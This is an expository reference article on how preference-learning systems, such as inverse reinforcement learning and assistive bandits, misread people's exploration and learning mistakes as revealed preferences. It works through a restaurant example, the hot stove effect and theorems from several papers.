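# Misreading exploration and learning as revealed preference

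## Inferring preferences from choices

A preference learner is a system that infers what a person values from what the person chooses. News feeds, film recommenders and some robots work this way. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea, and one way it goes wrong, with a personal robot helping someone organise a desk. The robot can't observe how comfortable a layout feels, only which layouts the person sets up, and it treats a layout that comes up more often as one the person likes more. But the person is still experimenting, and might put the monitor on the left for a few days and then on the right to see what works. The robot mistakes these trials for preferences and may restore a layout the person was about to abandon.

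The robot's arithmetic is correct, but its mistake is to assume that people already know what they like and choose it, apart from occasional random errors. Much of economics and machine learning relies on some version of this assumption, and it works well for many purposes.

### Revealed preference

Economists who infer revealed preference treat a choice as evidence that the person values the chosen option more than the ones passed over. Earlier economists had mostly explained decisions by the pursuit of pleasure, which nobody could measure accurately. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without referring to pleasure or any other mental state. The simplest such rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) counts X as at least as good as Y if the person picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. The weak axiom of revealed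 preference adds a consistency condition that someone who picks X when Y is available should not pick Y and reject X from any other set containing both.

A person who puts the monitor on the left side of the desk on Monday and on the right on Tuesday, with the same furniture and the same options, may be finding out which layout is better. Such a person is neither indifferent between the layouts nor inconsistent, but those are the only two interpretations the theory allows when taken literally.

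Philosophers who hold that preferences are states of mind, and not just patterns in behaviour, point out that most choices depend on what a person believes as well as what they value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts choosing between two pieces of candy, which may express a preference fairly directly, with choosing a course of higher education, which depends on what one believes the course will lead to. An observer who sees only the choice cannot tell how much of it came from the belief. Economists have largely not followed Samuelson in removing mental states from the concept of preference, but they still routinely infer preferences from observed choices.

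### Inverse reinforcement learning

The computer science version is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers the reward function that the behaviour serves. This is useful for tasks such as scrambling an egg, which many people can demonstrate but nobody knows how to write a reward function for. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a Google model of travellers' route preferences as the largest published real-world application. Google fitted the model to 110 million Google Maps trips, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and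 inverse reinforcement learning*, restate inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of finding out what a decision maker prefers, and by how much.

Real behaviour is never perfectly consistent, so a method of this kind needs some account of error. The standard one is the Boltzmann formula. If an option $a$ is worth $v(a)$ to the person, then the person picks it with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta v(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta v(a')}}$$

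where the sum runs over all the options on offer. (In tasks with many steps, $v(a)$ stands for everything the person can expect to gain by taking $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards.) The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. As *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains, a $\beta$ of zero gives uniformly random choice, while as $\beta$ grows without limit the person takes the best option every time. Suppose one layout is worth one unit more than the only alternative. With $\beta=1$ the person sets up the better layout about 73 percent of the time, and with $\beta=3$ about 95 percent of the time. Researchers call a person who follows the formula Boltzmann-rational.

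Economists had derived the same expression from different assumptions. In their models, as Rawat and Rust describe them, the person always picks the best option, but an option's value includes a momentary component that the observer cannot see. In the first Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning, from 2007, the same randomness represents the person's failures to pick the best option. In both interpretations, the randomness is unrelated to learning.

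In a simpler model, without exponentials, the person picks the best option with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and picks at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Chan and colleagues call this person $\varepsilon$-optimal. A Boltzmann-rational person often picks a nearly-best option and rarely picks a terrible one, whereas an $\varepsilon$-optimal person who is picking at random is equally likely to pick either.

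This reference uses one name, the settled-chooser model, for both. They share two assumptions.

One assumption is that the person knows what the options are worth. Chan and colleagues make a fairly weak version of it, requiring the person to know this at least well enough to select the best option. Economists make a similar assumption, called rational expectations, which is roughly that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct. Rawat and Rust point out that even methods that avoid modelling those consequences rely on this assumption implicitly, and they call it a strong one that may be dubious.

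The other is that each choice is a fresh draw. Given the true values, what a person picks today does not depend on how yesterday's pick turned out. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this down as an explicit modelling assumption, and it lets them multiply:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_n\mid v)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(a_t\mid v)$$

Bayes' rule then turns this product into a posterior, the probabilities a reasoner assigns to the person's possible values after accounting for the evidence.

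The multiplication has a consequence that is easy to miss. Take two layouts, A and B, that are both available every morning, and let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the number of mornings on which the person picks each. The values that fit the Boltzmann model best satisfy

$$v(A)-v(B)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{n_A}{n_B}$$

and the order of the choices has dropped out entirely. Seven mornings with the monitor on the left and three with it on the right favour the left by about $0.85/\beta$, whether the three mornings on the right came first, last or scattered in between. A human onlooker who saw seven on the left followed by three on the right would at least wonder whether the person had found something better.

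People still use the model partly because it works even when people choose quite clumsily. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis showed that they could recover preferences accurately from suboptimal behaviour, and could then compute a way of acting that served the person's preferences better than the person's own behaviour did. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that a Boltzmann model with a fitted $\beta$ also approximates many known systematic biases and leads to better estimates of the reward. However, as the equation above shows, changing $\beta$ changes how much each choice counts but not the sign of the difference, so the option picked more often comes out ahead whatever $\beta$ is.

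The settled-chooser model is still the default. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that most algorithms assume that the observed behaviour is optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or optimal for an objective that includes a bonus for randomising (which gives a formula of the same shape as Boltzmann rationality). "Misspecification" in the title means fitting a model of the person that is false in a way that affects the conclusions. The settled-chooser model may be close to the truth for a commuter who has driven the same roads for ten years, but it probably isn't for a visitor in a rented car.

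### Choosing while still finding out

The bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", is the usual mathematical setting for a person who does not yet know the values of their options. The player chooses among several options, called arms. Each arm pays out at random around an average that the player does not know, and the player learns about an arm only by pulling it. The aim is to collect as much as possible over many rounds. Exploitation means pulling the arm that looks best so far, while exploration means pulling another arm to learn about it, usually giving up some expected payoff now for the chance of doing better later.

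Regret measures the price: the total payoff lost by not having taken the best option every time. If $\mu^*$ is the average payoff of the best arm, $\mu_k$ that of arm $k$, and $T_k(t)$ the number of times the player has pulled arm $k$ by round $t$, then

$$\text{regret}(t)=\sum_k(\mu^*-\mu_k)\,T_k(t)$$

If two desk layouts give an average of 8 and 5 points of comfort a day, spending ten days in the worse one loses 30 points. No strategy avoids all such losses. Chan and colleagues cite the classical result that for any strategy there are bandit problems on which expected regret, the total of these losses, grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Good strategies match that rate. A sensible player therefore keeps testing the less promising options, at longer and longer intervals, so choosing an inferior option is sometimes part of competent learning.

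A learner model describes a person whose choices depend on what earlier choices taught them. One simple learner follows the $\varepsilon$-greedy rule: with probability $1-\varepsilon$, take the option that has done best so far, and otherwise pick at random. The $\varepsilon$-optimal person differs only in taking the option that is actually best, rather than the one that has done best so far. The $\varepsilon$-greedy person can favour the wrong option for a long time after an unlucky start, and each pick depends on past payoffs, which the observer usually cannot see.

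Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, make a similar repair to the Boltzmann formula. At time $t$ their learner picks option $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\hat v_t(a)}$, where $\hat v_t(a)$ is the person's current estimate of its value, and they require these estimates to approach the true values over time. Replacing $v$ with $\hat v_t$ lets the formula describe someone who is still learning. As they put it, "Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning or exploration"; it describes a person who fails to optimise values that are already fixed. They also consider a learner about whom they assume only that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

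The economists' framework can be corrected in the same way. Rawat and Rust note that a model of someone who gathers information over a series of choices has to include the person's current beliefs about what each option would bring, because those beliefs help determine the next choice. They give the bandit problem as the classic example. They also note that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational, or on distinguishing an inability to optimise from irrational beliefs.

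### Trial choices, learning mistakes and curiosity

A person who is still learning can mislead a preference learner in more than one way.

A trial choice is one made at least partly to find out how good an option is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a film viewer who tries a range of genres before deciding that thrillers are the most enjoyable. The viewer watched a musical and a western to find out how enjoyable they were, but a recommender that treats those choices as preferences will keep suggesting musicals and westerns.

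A learning mistake is a choice based on a false belief about an option, where more experience would correct the belief. For example, a commuter might take the bus once, on a morning of roadworks, conclude that it takes an hour, and drive to work for the next two years, even though the bus normally takes twenty minutes and the commuter would prefer it. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) use a case with a shorter-lived error: someone walks a roundabout route through a neighbourhood where the noodle shop is closed, and eats at a vegetarian café. The person may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. Their model allows for this kind of false belief. The higher the probability it assigns to the person having believed the shop was open, the more strongly the route counts as evidence that the person likes noodles.

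A curiosity-driven choice satisfies a wish to know, whether or not the knowledge helps later choices. For example, someone might see a headline about how giant squid mate, read the whole article, and have no further interest in squid. The wish to know how they mate is not a preference for more articles about squid, and it is debatable whether it is a preference at all.

These categories overlap. A first evening at the opera can be both a trial and a piece of curiosity, and someone may go because of a mistaken idea of what opera is like. Random slips are easier to tell apart from these categories. A slip, such as a tap on the wrong tile, has no connection with what happened before, and its effect averages out as records accumulate, so the settled-chooser model handles it well. Trial choices tend to come early and become less frequent as the person learns. But learning mistakes can perpetuate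 themselves, because the commuter who avoids the bus never takes the second ride that would correct the belief. Evans and colleagues argue in general against treating everything as random noise. If a systematic error repeatedly keeps a person from a preferred option, an observer who expects only random errors might conclude that the person does not want it.

Learning is hard to separate from a real change of taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes preferences that change because of a new belief from those that change because the person values things differently. A person who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may stop preferring fluoride toothpaste, though they care about their teeth as much as before. A person who grows tired of one mustard and starts to like another may not have learned any new fact. Where to draw the line depends partly on theory. The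 economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences plus changing information about prices and incomes could account for addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that changes in belief can explain every case.

The difference matters for a preference learner even when the records look alike. Suppose someone buys brand A all winter and brand B from March. If their taste changed, the winter purchases were good evidence of what they preferred that winter, and the system only has to give old data less weight. If they were trying A out, those purchases were weak evidence of a liking for A even at the time. Giving old data less weight happens to help in this case too, but it does not help with the commuter, whose most recent choices are as mistaken as the early ones.

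A system that misreads such choices can estimate the person's preferences wrongly, ranking driving above the bus, or the abandoned layout above the one the person would have kept. It can also be too confident in its estimate, even when the estimate happens to be right. If the system treats every choice as independent, it multiplies their probabilities and counts two years of driving as several hundred pieces of evidence, although nearly all of those drives trace back to one morning of roadworks. Chan and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in simulation after only five choices, and for some kinds of learner the system's posterior was less accurate about the person's true values than its prior.

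Overconfidence is itself a problem because a system can use its uncertainty to decide when to ask. Bajgar and colleagues designed their method to track uncertainty partly so that the system can request the demonstrations that would teach it most. A system that has become sure the commuter likes driving has little reason to suggest the bus or ask about it.

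## A worked example with two restaurants

Suppose a diner eats out once a week and chooses between two restaurants. The diner knows from experience that a meal at restaurant A is pleasant half the time. Restaurant B has just opened. Meals there are pleasant with some fixed probability $p$ that the diner does not know, and before the first visit every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each week the diner goes wherever a pleasant meal looks more likely, and picks B if the two look equal. Chan and colleagues call this arrangement, with one option of known value and one of unknown value, a 1½-arm bandit, and use it in a proof about robot assistants.

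A preference learner has a record of where the diner ate for ten weeks, but not of how the meals turned out. The diner went to B in the first week and to A in the other nine. Before the first week, the odds that A was better for this diner were even. How sure should the preference learner now be that A is better, meaning that $p$ is below one half?

### The same ten weeks under two models

Take the settled-chooser model first, with slips 5 percent of the time. If A is better, the diner slipped once and chose correctly nine times. If B is better, the diner chose correctly once and slipped nine times in a row. The ratio of the two probabilities is

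$$\frac{0.05\times 0.95^9}{0.95\times 0.05^9}=19^8\approx 17\text{ billion}$$

so the preference learner ends up 17 billion to one in favour of A.

The learner model follows what the diner could have known each week. After $s$ pleasant meals and $f$ disappointing ones at B, Bayes' rule puts the diner's estimate of $p$ at $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$. That is one half before the first visit, which is a tie with A, so the diner tries B. A pleasant meal would have raised the estimate to 2/3 and brought the diner back the next week. The diner didn't come back, so the meal was disappointing and the estimate fell to 1/3. A disappointing meal has probability $1-p$, and weighting the possible values of $p$ accordingly gives

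$$P\left(p<\tfrac12\mid\text{record}\right)=\int_0^{1/2}2(1-p)\,dp=\frac34$$

or odds of 3 to 1 in favour of A.

The nine weeks at A contribute only one piece of information, and it arrives in week two. The learner model gives the whole record the probability

$$P(B,A,A,\dots,A\mid p)=1\times(1-p)\times1\times\cdots\times1$$

The first factor is 1 because the diner goes to B when the estimates are tied, whatever $p$ is. The second is the chance of a disappointing first meal, which leads the diner to choose A in week two. Every later factor is 1 because the diner learns nothing about B by eating at A. The estimate for B stays at 1/3, and the diner keeps going back to A however good or bad B is. Because these later factors are the same for every $p$, they don't shift the odds. If the diner eats at A for another ninety weeks, the odds are still 3 to 1 under the learner model, but $19^{98}$ to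 1 under the settled-chooser model.

The settled-chooser model treats each week's choice as independent evidence of which restaurant is better, the same error it makes with the commuter's two years of driving. Assuming a higher slip rate makes the odds grow more slowly but doesn't stop them growing. A slip rate of 10 percent fits the record best, since one choice in ten went to B, and it gives odds of 43 million to one that A is better. Even a slip rate of 40 percent, which makes the diner barely better than a coin flip, gives 26 to 1 after ten weeks, and every further week at A multiplies those odds by 1.5.

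The length of the trial also affects the two models' results differently. Suppose the diner had spent three weeks at B before moving to A for seven. Under the learner model, the diner must have had one pleasant meal at B followed by two disappointing ones, and the odds that A is better are 11 to 5. This is a little weaker than 3 to 1 because one of the three meals at B was pleasant. The settled-chooser model gives odds of 130,000 to 1 for the same ten weeks.

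### How often the diner settles in the wrong place

Odds of 3 to 1 leave a substantial chance that B is the better restaurant, so it's worth calculating how often that happens.

The diner's estimate stays at one half or above until the disappointing meals at B outnumber the pleasant ones. The diner keeps going to B until that happens, then leaves for good. Probability textbooks call this gambler's ruin, the problem in which a gambler starts with one coin, wins or loses a coin on each bet, and has to stop when the money runs out.

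Suppose B in truth pleases this diner 80 percent of the time. Let $h$ be the probability that the diner eventually leaves. With probability 0.2 the first meal disappoints and the diner leaves at once. With probability 0.8 it pleases, and B now has two coins to lose, each of which it eventually loses with probability $h$. Therefore

$$h=0.2+0.8h^2$$

which has the solutions $h=1$ and $h=0.2/0.8=1/4$. The smaller one is the answer whenever B pleases more than half the time. A quarter of the diners for whom B is much the better restaurant therefore end up at A permanently, most of them after a single meal. If B pleases 60 percent of the time, the share is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

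Averaged over all the initially possible values of $p$, about 69 percent of diners settle at A, and about 28 percent of those would have been better off at B. If a preference learner's only data is that someone is a regular at A, it should therefore assign odds of about 2.6 to 1 that A is better for that person.

The opposite mistake is never permanent. If B is worse than A, a diner who keeps eating at B will eventually have more disappointing meals than pleasant ones and leave.

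### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this lopsidedness the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. People go back to options they overestimate, and the extra experience corrects the error, but they avoid options they underestimate, so those errors last.

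The original theory assumed that a bad impression leads to avoidance. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that a negative bias can arise even if a bad impression only reduces the number of later tries. In one of the paper's examples, a learner samples an option twice, then ten more times if the first two results averaged above zero but only once more if they didn't. The option is worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner simply averages all the results, yet the expected final average is −0.141, and the final average is negative 59 percent of the time. This happens because later results dilute a good start, which makes up two of twelve observations, more than a bad start, which makes up two of three. The bias disappears if the learner keeps sampling for long enough.

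Denrell found that using Bayes' rule only partly prevents this bias. Across all Bayesian learners, the average final belief equals the average initial belief, but when good impressions lead to more sampling, most learners end up below that average. The proof of the second result assumes bell-shaped distributions. The same pattern appears in the restaurant example, where every diner reasons correctly from what they ate. The 69 percent who settle at A all finish with an estimate for B below one half, and the other 31 percent rate B highly enough to bring the average back to exactly one half.

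Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) produced the effect with people in *Preference Discovery*. Their 646 participants spent a budget over 10 or 20 rounds on "bread", worth a known 65 points a unit, and on invented fruits, each worth between 50 and 80 points. The points converted to money. Participants began with noisy guesses at the fruits' values that were accurate on average, and they learned a fruit's true value by buying one unit. By the last round, their beliefs were 2 to 3 points too low, and after 20 rounds their beliefs about the fruits they had never tried were about 15 points too low.

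In the 20-round version, three quarters of the participants bought nothing new in the last five rounds, so an observer would have seen fairly steady habits. But many of them had not tried every fruit that was better than bread. Delaney and colleagues found that about 12 percent of participants by their strictest definition, and about a third by their loosest, had no reason left to try anything new but were still missing something better. They conclude that we should expect people who have stopped experimenting to make stable choices, whether or not they have found out what they like.

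The loss in this game was modest, since participants in the 20-round version were earning about 95 percent of the maximum by the end. Untried fruit did not account for the whole gap, because in 21 percent of all choices people picked a fruit they had already tried over an available one they knew was better. These look like ordinary slips, which the settled-chooser model is built to handle.

The effect can also spread from one person to many. Denrell points out that when buyers avoid a product with poor reviews, few new reviews arrive to correct the old ones. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes the general case, in which each agent prefers to take what looks best rather than explore for others' benefit. It cites proofs that such groups can get stuck on worse options in a wide variety of learning problems. A preference learner that pools the records of thousands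 of customers might therefore still be relying on evidence from a few early meals.

### Why a rational diner can stop too soon

The diner in the example is short-sighted and never goes back to B just to check. A more sensible diner would consider what they might learn from another visit and give B more chances, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

Suppose the diner discounts the future, so that each meal counts 10 percent less than the one before. All future meals together then count as much as nine meals today. After two disappointments in a row at B, the diner's estimate of $p$ is 1/4, so a third visit means an expected loss of a quarter of a pleasant meal compared with going to A. The chance that B is better than A has fallen to 1/8, and if B is better, it is better by 1/8 on average. Suppose, generously, that the diner would learn $p$ exactly from the third meal. The expected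 gain would then be 1/64 of a pleasant meal each week from then on, which is worth 9/64 today, or about 0.14. That is less than the loss of 0.25, so the diner is right to stop going to B.

If B pleases diners 80 percent of the time, 4 percent of them will have two bad meals there to start, so at least 4 percent of these rational diners will abandon the better restaurant for good. A more patient diner would tolerate a longer run of bad meals, but at any fixed discount rate, a long enough run justifies giving up, and some diners will have one.

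Economists have long known this. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who chooses from a finite list of prices without knowing how demand depends on price. Even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the truth about demand. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a much broader class of problems and showed that beliefs settle in the long run, though not always on the truth. For multi-armed bandit problems, Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, traced incomplete learning to discounting. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, describe it as well known that a learner who discounts the future and must learn about each option separately always has some chance of optimally settling on a worse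 one.

A learner sometimes settles into a habit that is wrong whatever the truth is. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, consider a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In one of their examples, a customer offered price $x$ buys with probability $1.4-0.9x$ under the first curve and $0.8-0.3x$ under the second. The best price is about 0.78 if the first curve is correct and about 1.33 if the second is. At a price of 1, however, both curves predict a sale half the time, so sales at that price carry no information about which curve is correct. A seller who comes to think the second curve exactly twice as likely as the first, and who picks whatever price maximises expected revenue on the next sale, will charge 1 and have no reason to change. An observer who took this steady price to be the best one for the seller would be wrong under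 either curve.

These results depend on their assumptions. Harrison and colleagues note that discounting is crucial in the economists' version. Someone who cares only about the long-run average can find the best option with certainty. For instance, they can follow a schedule from Francetich and Kreps, in which they check every option in periods 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and choose the best-looking one in between.

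It also matters that eating at A teaches a diner nothing about B. In *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis analysed problems in which every option's payoff depends on the same unknown number, so each choice gives information about all the others. That might be roughly true of two restaurants that buy their fish from the same new supplier. In such problems, even a short-sighted learner settles on the best option with probability one. But if there is also an option whose average payoff is already known, both the short-sighted learner and the optimal one can settle permanently on it even when another option is better. Restaurant A is such an option, and I think most of the things people already do every week are too.

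An assistant that copies the diner's most frequent choice can make the mistake permanent, as Chan and colleagues proved for this kind of learner.

### Trying the restaurant one expects to like less

So far the diner has first gone to B on a tie, so the first choice was at least no worse than the alternative. A trial choice can go further than that. Change the example so that B is either very good or very bad for this diner: with probability 0.3 it pleases 90 percent of the time, and otherwise only 10 percent of the time. The chance of a pleasant first meal at B is then

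$$0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.1=0.34$$

against 0.5 at A. Going to B once costs 0.16 of a pleasant meal.

In return the diner finds out a good deal about B. If the meal disappoints, the diner goes back to A and has lost nothing further. If it pleases, which happens with probability 0.34, the chance that B is the very good kind rises from 0.3 to about 0.79, and the chance that the next meal there pleases is about 0.74. That is 0.24 better than A, so the expected gain on each later meal is $0.34\times0.235$, or 0.08. Two later meals repay the cost and a third puts the diner ahead. (A diner who is ready to return to A if the second meal at B goes badly does slightly better than this, and comes out ahead with just two.)

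A newcomer to the town should therefore start with B, while someone with the same tastes and beliefs who is leaving after tomorrow's dinner should go to A both nights. A preference learner using the settled-chooser model sees the newcomer's first choice and multiplies the odds in favour of B by 19, even though the newcomer thinks B is probably the worse restaurant. Under the learner model, the first visit gives no evidence about which restaurant is better, because the newcomer would have gone to B either way. The second week's choice does give evidence, because the newcomer returns to B if the first meal was pleasant and switches to A if it wasn't.

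In *Preference discovery and experimentation*, Cooke (2017) built a formal theory of choice on this trade-off, for a person who learns how much they like something by consuming it. Real people seem to follow the logic only loosely. In the fruit experiment, participants with 20 rounds had more to gain from early trials than those with 10, yet they tried fewer of the available fruits in the first round, though they tried new ones faster after that.

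Some evidence suggests that people will pay for this kind of information. Shoppers in laboratory auctions often bid surprisingly high prices for new foods, and *Preference Learning in Consecutive Experimental Auctions* tested whether this was because the food was unfamiliar or because the auction was. Participants bid in four consecutive auctions for candy bars, mangos and irradiated meat. The results suggest that people bid high mainly to find out whether they would like the unfamiliar food. Such a bid includes a payment for information, so a seller who reads it as the value of the food itself will expect too much from the second sale.

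## What has been proved about treating learners as settled

The restaurant example has one diner, two options and convenient numbers. Several groups have proved more general theorems about an observer who watches somebody learn. The observer can often identify the best option even with a wrong model of the person, but working out how much worse the other options are requires much stronger assumptions.

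### A robot that sees choices but not payoffs

Chan and colleagues define an assistive multi-armed bandit, a bandit problem with two players. In each round the person proposes an option, and the robot either carries it out or overrules the person and carries out a different one. The person then experiences the payoff, but the robot never sees it, so the robot can learn what the person likes only from the proposals. The person can learn about the options only from what the robot carries out. The aim is to keep the person's regret low.

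Helping a settled chooser turns out to be easy. Suppose the person proposes option $k$ with the same probability $f_k$ in every round, independently of what happened before, and proposes the best option with the highest probability, $f^*$. The robot keeps a tally and carries out whichever option the person has proposed most often. Proposition 1 bounds the expected regret over any number of rounds:

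$$E[\text{regret}]\le\sum_{k}\frac{\mu^*-\mu_k}{(\sqrt{f^*}-\sqrt{f_k})^2}$$

where the sum runs over the inferior options. The robot only errs in rounds when an inferior option leads or ties in the tally. The chance of that shrinks exponentially as the tally grows, so the chances add up to a finite number. Take the two desk layouts worth 8 and 5 points of comfort a day, and a person who proposes the better one 95 percent of the time. The total loss is then at most about 5.3 points, however many years the arrangement lasts. If the person proposes the better layout only 60 percent of the time, the bound is about 148 points, which is still finite. A player who has to learn from payoffs, by contrast, faces regret that never stops growing. The settled chooser already has the knowledge, and the robot only needs to filter out the slips.

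Proposition 2 concerns a learner who proposes the option with the best average so far more often than any other. Chan and colleagues show that a robot can make the pair consistent, meaning that their average regret per round shrinks to zero. The robot reserves some rounds for trying each option regardless of what the person proposes. These rounds become rarer but never stop. In all other rounds, the robot carries out the person's most frequent proposal. Because the person keeps experiencing every option, their averages approach the true values, and they eventually propose the best option most often. In practice, the robot would occasionally set up a desk layout the person had stopped asking for.

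### Copying the most frequent proposal

A simpler robot skips the reserved rounds and copies the person's most frequent proposal. By Proposition 3, this robot is also consistent if the person proposes the best option most often. A settled chooser meets this condition whatever the robot does, but a learner might not, because what a learner proposes depends on what the robot has let them try.

Proposition 4 gives a case where copying fails. One of the two options has a known value, and the person is purely greedy, always proposing whatever looks best so far. If the person proposes the known option and the robot carries it out, the person learns nothing new and proposes it again. That puts the known option further ahead in the tally, so the robot carries it out again, and they never switch. This happens with positive probability even when the other option is better, so the average regret per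 round stays above zero.

Such a robot books the restaurant the diner has asked for most often, breaking ties in favor of the latest request. In week one the diner asks for B and gets it. If the meal disappoints, the diner asks for A in week two, which ties the count, so the robot books A. From then on the diner asks for A every week. If B pleases the diner 80 percent of the time, one diner in five is stuck with A by the second week, and about 21 percent get stuck eventually.

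Without the robot, 25 percent would have been, so the copying robot helps a little in this example. After a long run at B, it keeps booking B for some weeks after the diner has asked to leave, and a few of those meals change the diner's mind. Proposition 4 shows that copying can leave a mistake in place that the robot of Proposition 2 would eventually correct for the same person, but it doesn't show that copying is worse than no help.

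The case is also special because it needs an option that teaches the person nothing and a person who never tries anything on a whim. But a less rigid person can do worse with the robot than alone. Suppose the diner asks for a restaurant at random one week in ten. Alone, they would visit B often enough to discover that it is good. Once A is ahead in the tally, the robot treats these random requests as slips and overrules them, and with positive probability A stays ahead forever. The proof of Proposition 4 does not cover this diner, but the same argument works, and in this case the robot is responsible for the loss.

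Chan and colleagues also proved that the best learners are not always the easiest people to help. In a problem where each payoff is either one or zero, a person who follows the win-stay-lose-shift rule proposes the same option again after a one and a random other option after a zero. Alone, they keep abandoning good options after a single failure, so their regret grows in proportion to time. With the right robot, they can match the best possible player (Proposition 5), because the robot can infer each payoff exactly from the next proposal and so can run any bandit strategy. A further result shows that for the robot to pick correctly among 16 options nearly every time, the proposals must carry at least about 3 bits of information about which option is best. A robot that only counts how often a win-stay-lose-shift person proposes each option discards most of that information.

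### The best option, but not the value of the rest

Chan and colleagues studied how well the pair does together. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer just by watching. They start with a learner whose average regret per round shrinks to zero, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

To name the best option, the observer can guess in each round that it is whatever the learner chose last time. The guesses are then the learner's own choices delayed by one round. If the learner's total regret after $T$ rounds is at most $f(T)$, acting on the guesses would cost at most $1+f(T)$. An observer who wants a single answer at the end can name the most frequent choice instead. With $K$ options, the learner must have taken it at least $T/K$ times. Each of those choices cost its shortfall $D$, the amount by which it falls below the best option, so

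$$D\le\frac{K\,f(T)}{T}$$

If a learner with five options loses no more than 100 points over 10,000 rounds compared with always choosing the best option, the option they choose most often is at most 0.05 points per round worse than the best one. An observer can therefore find an option that close to the best by counting choices, without modeling how the person learns.

All of these results depend on the assumption that regret per round vanishes. That assumption fails for the short-sighted diner and for learners who discount the future. An observer who applies the guarantee to a regular at restaurant A therefore assumes that the regular is neither of these, although these are the cases that matter.

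Even when the assumption holds, the observer cannot find out how much the person values the other options. If someone orders a flat white every morning, their behaviour is perfect whether they value every coffee on the menu equally or value the flat white at 1 and everything else at 0. The two cases produce identical records however long the observer watches, so any values the observer guesses will be far from the true values in at least one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can recover the full set of values from every learner of this kind.

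They do have a positive result, for a learner who chooses by the Boltzmann formula from estimates that approach the true values. The observer takes the share of times the learner chose each option and runs the formula backwards. This is the same calculation that the settled-chooser model uses when it reads a difference in value off $\ln(n_A/n_B)$. So there is at least one kind of learner for whom ignoring the learning does no lasting harm, since the early confused choices eventually become a negligible part of the record. With probability $1-\delta$, the error in each estimated value at round $t$ is at most

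$$\frac{2}{\beta\kappa_t}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K(T-1)/\delta)}{t-1}}+\frac{1}{\kappa_t}\cdot\frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}$$

once the learner has tried every option. The first term comes from having only a finite sample of choices. In the second, $f$ now stands for the running total of the learner's own estimation errors. The number $\kappa_t$ is the share of choices that go to the least popular option (the smaller of its share so far and its eventual share). That one option sets the guarantee for all of them: if it gets one choice in a hundred, the bound on every estimated value is ten times looser than if it gets one in ten.

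The bound is loose. With $\beta=1$, a 95 percent guarantee and two options, one of which is chosen a tenth of the time, the first term is still about 1.0 after 10,000 rounds, although the true values differ by only 2.2. The actual error would usually be far smaller.

A more serious limitation is that the result describes a learner who, with a fixed $\beta$, keeps taking inferior options at a steady rate even after learning all there is to know. These choices reveal the learner's values, but they also mean that regret per round never vanishes. If the learner stopped choosing inferior options, the observer would get no further evidence about them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer can do well by other measures with a Boltzmann learner, but the question is still open.

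### What a learner's hesitations reveal

Even if a record of identical choices reveals nothing about the rejected options, the choices a person made before settling might. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) define the inverse bandit problem as estimating the average payoff of every option from the sequence of choices alone, given that the person was learning.

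Their first theorem sets a limit. Let $E[n_k]$ be the expected number of times the learner tries option $k$. For any estimation method, there are two nearly identical bandit problems such that on at least one of them

$$E\big[|\hat\mu_k-\mu_k|\big]\ge\frac{1}{16}\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{E[n_k]}},\,1\right)$$

The proof works by changing the value of option $k$ by a small amount, of order $1/\sqrt{E[n_k]}$, and leaving everything else alone. The learner tries option $k$ an average of $E[n_k]$ times, which is too few to detect the change reliably, even for somebody who sees the payoffs. An observer who sees only the choices cannot know more than the learner could have known, so the limit holds even if the observer knows exactly how the learner makes decisions.

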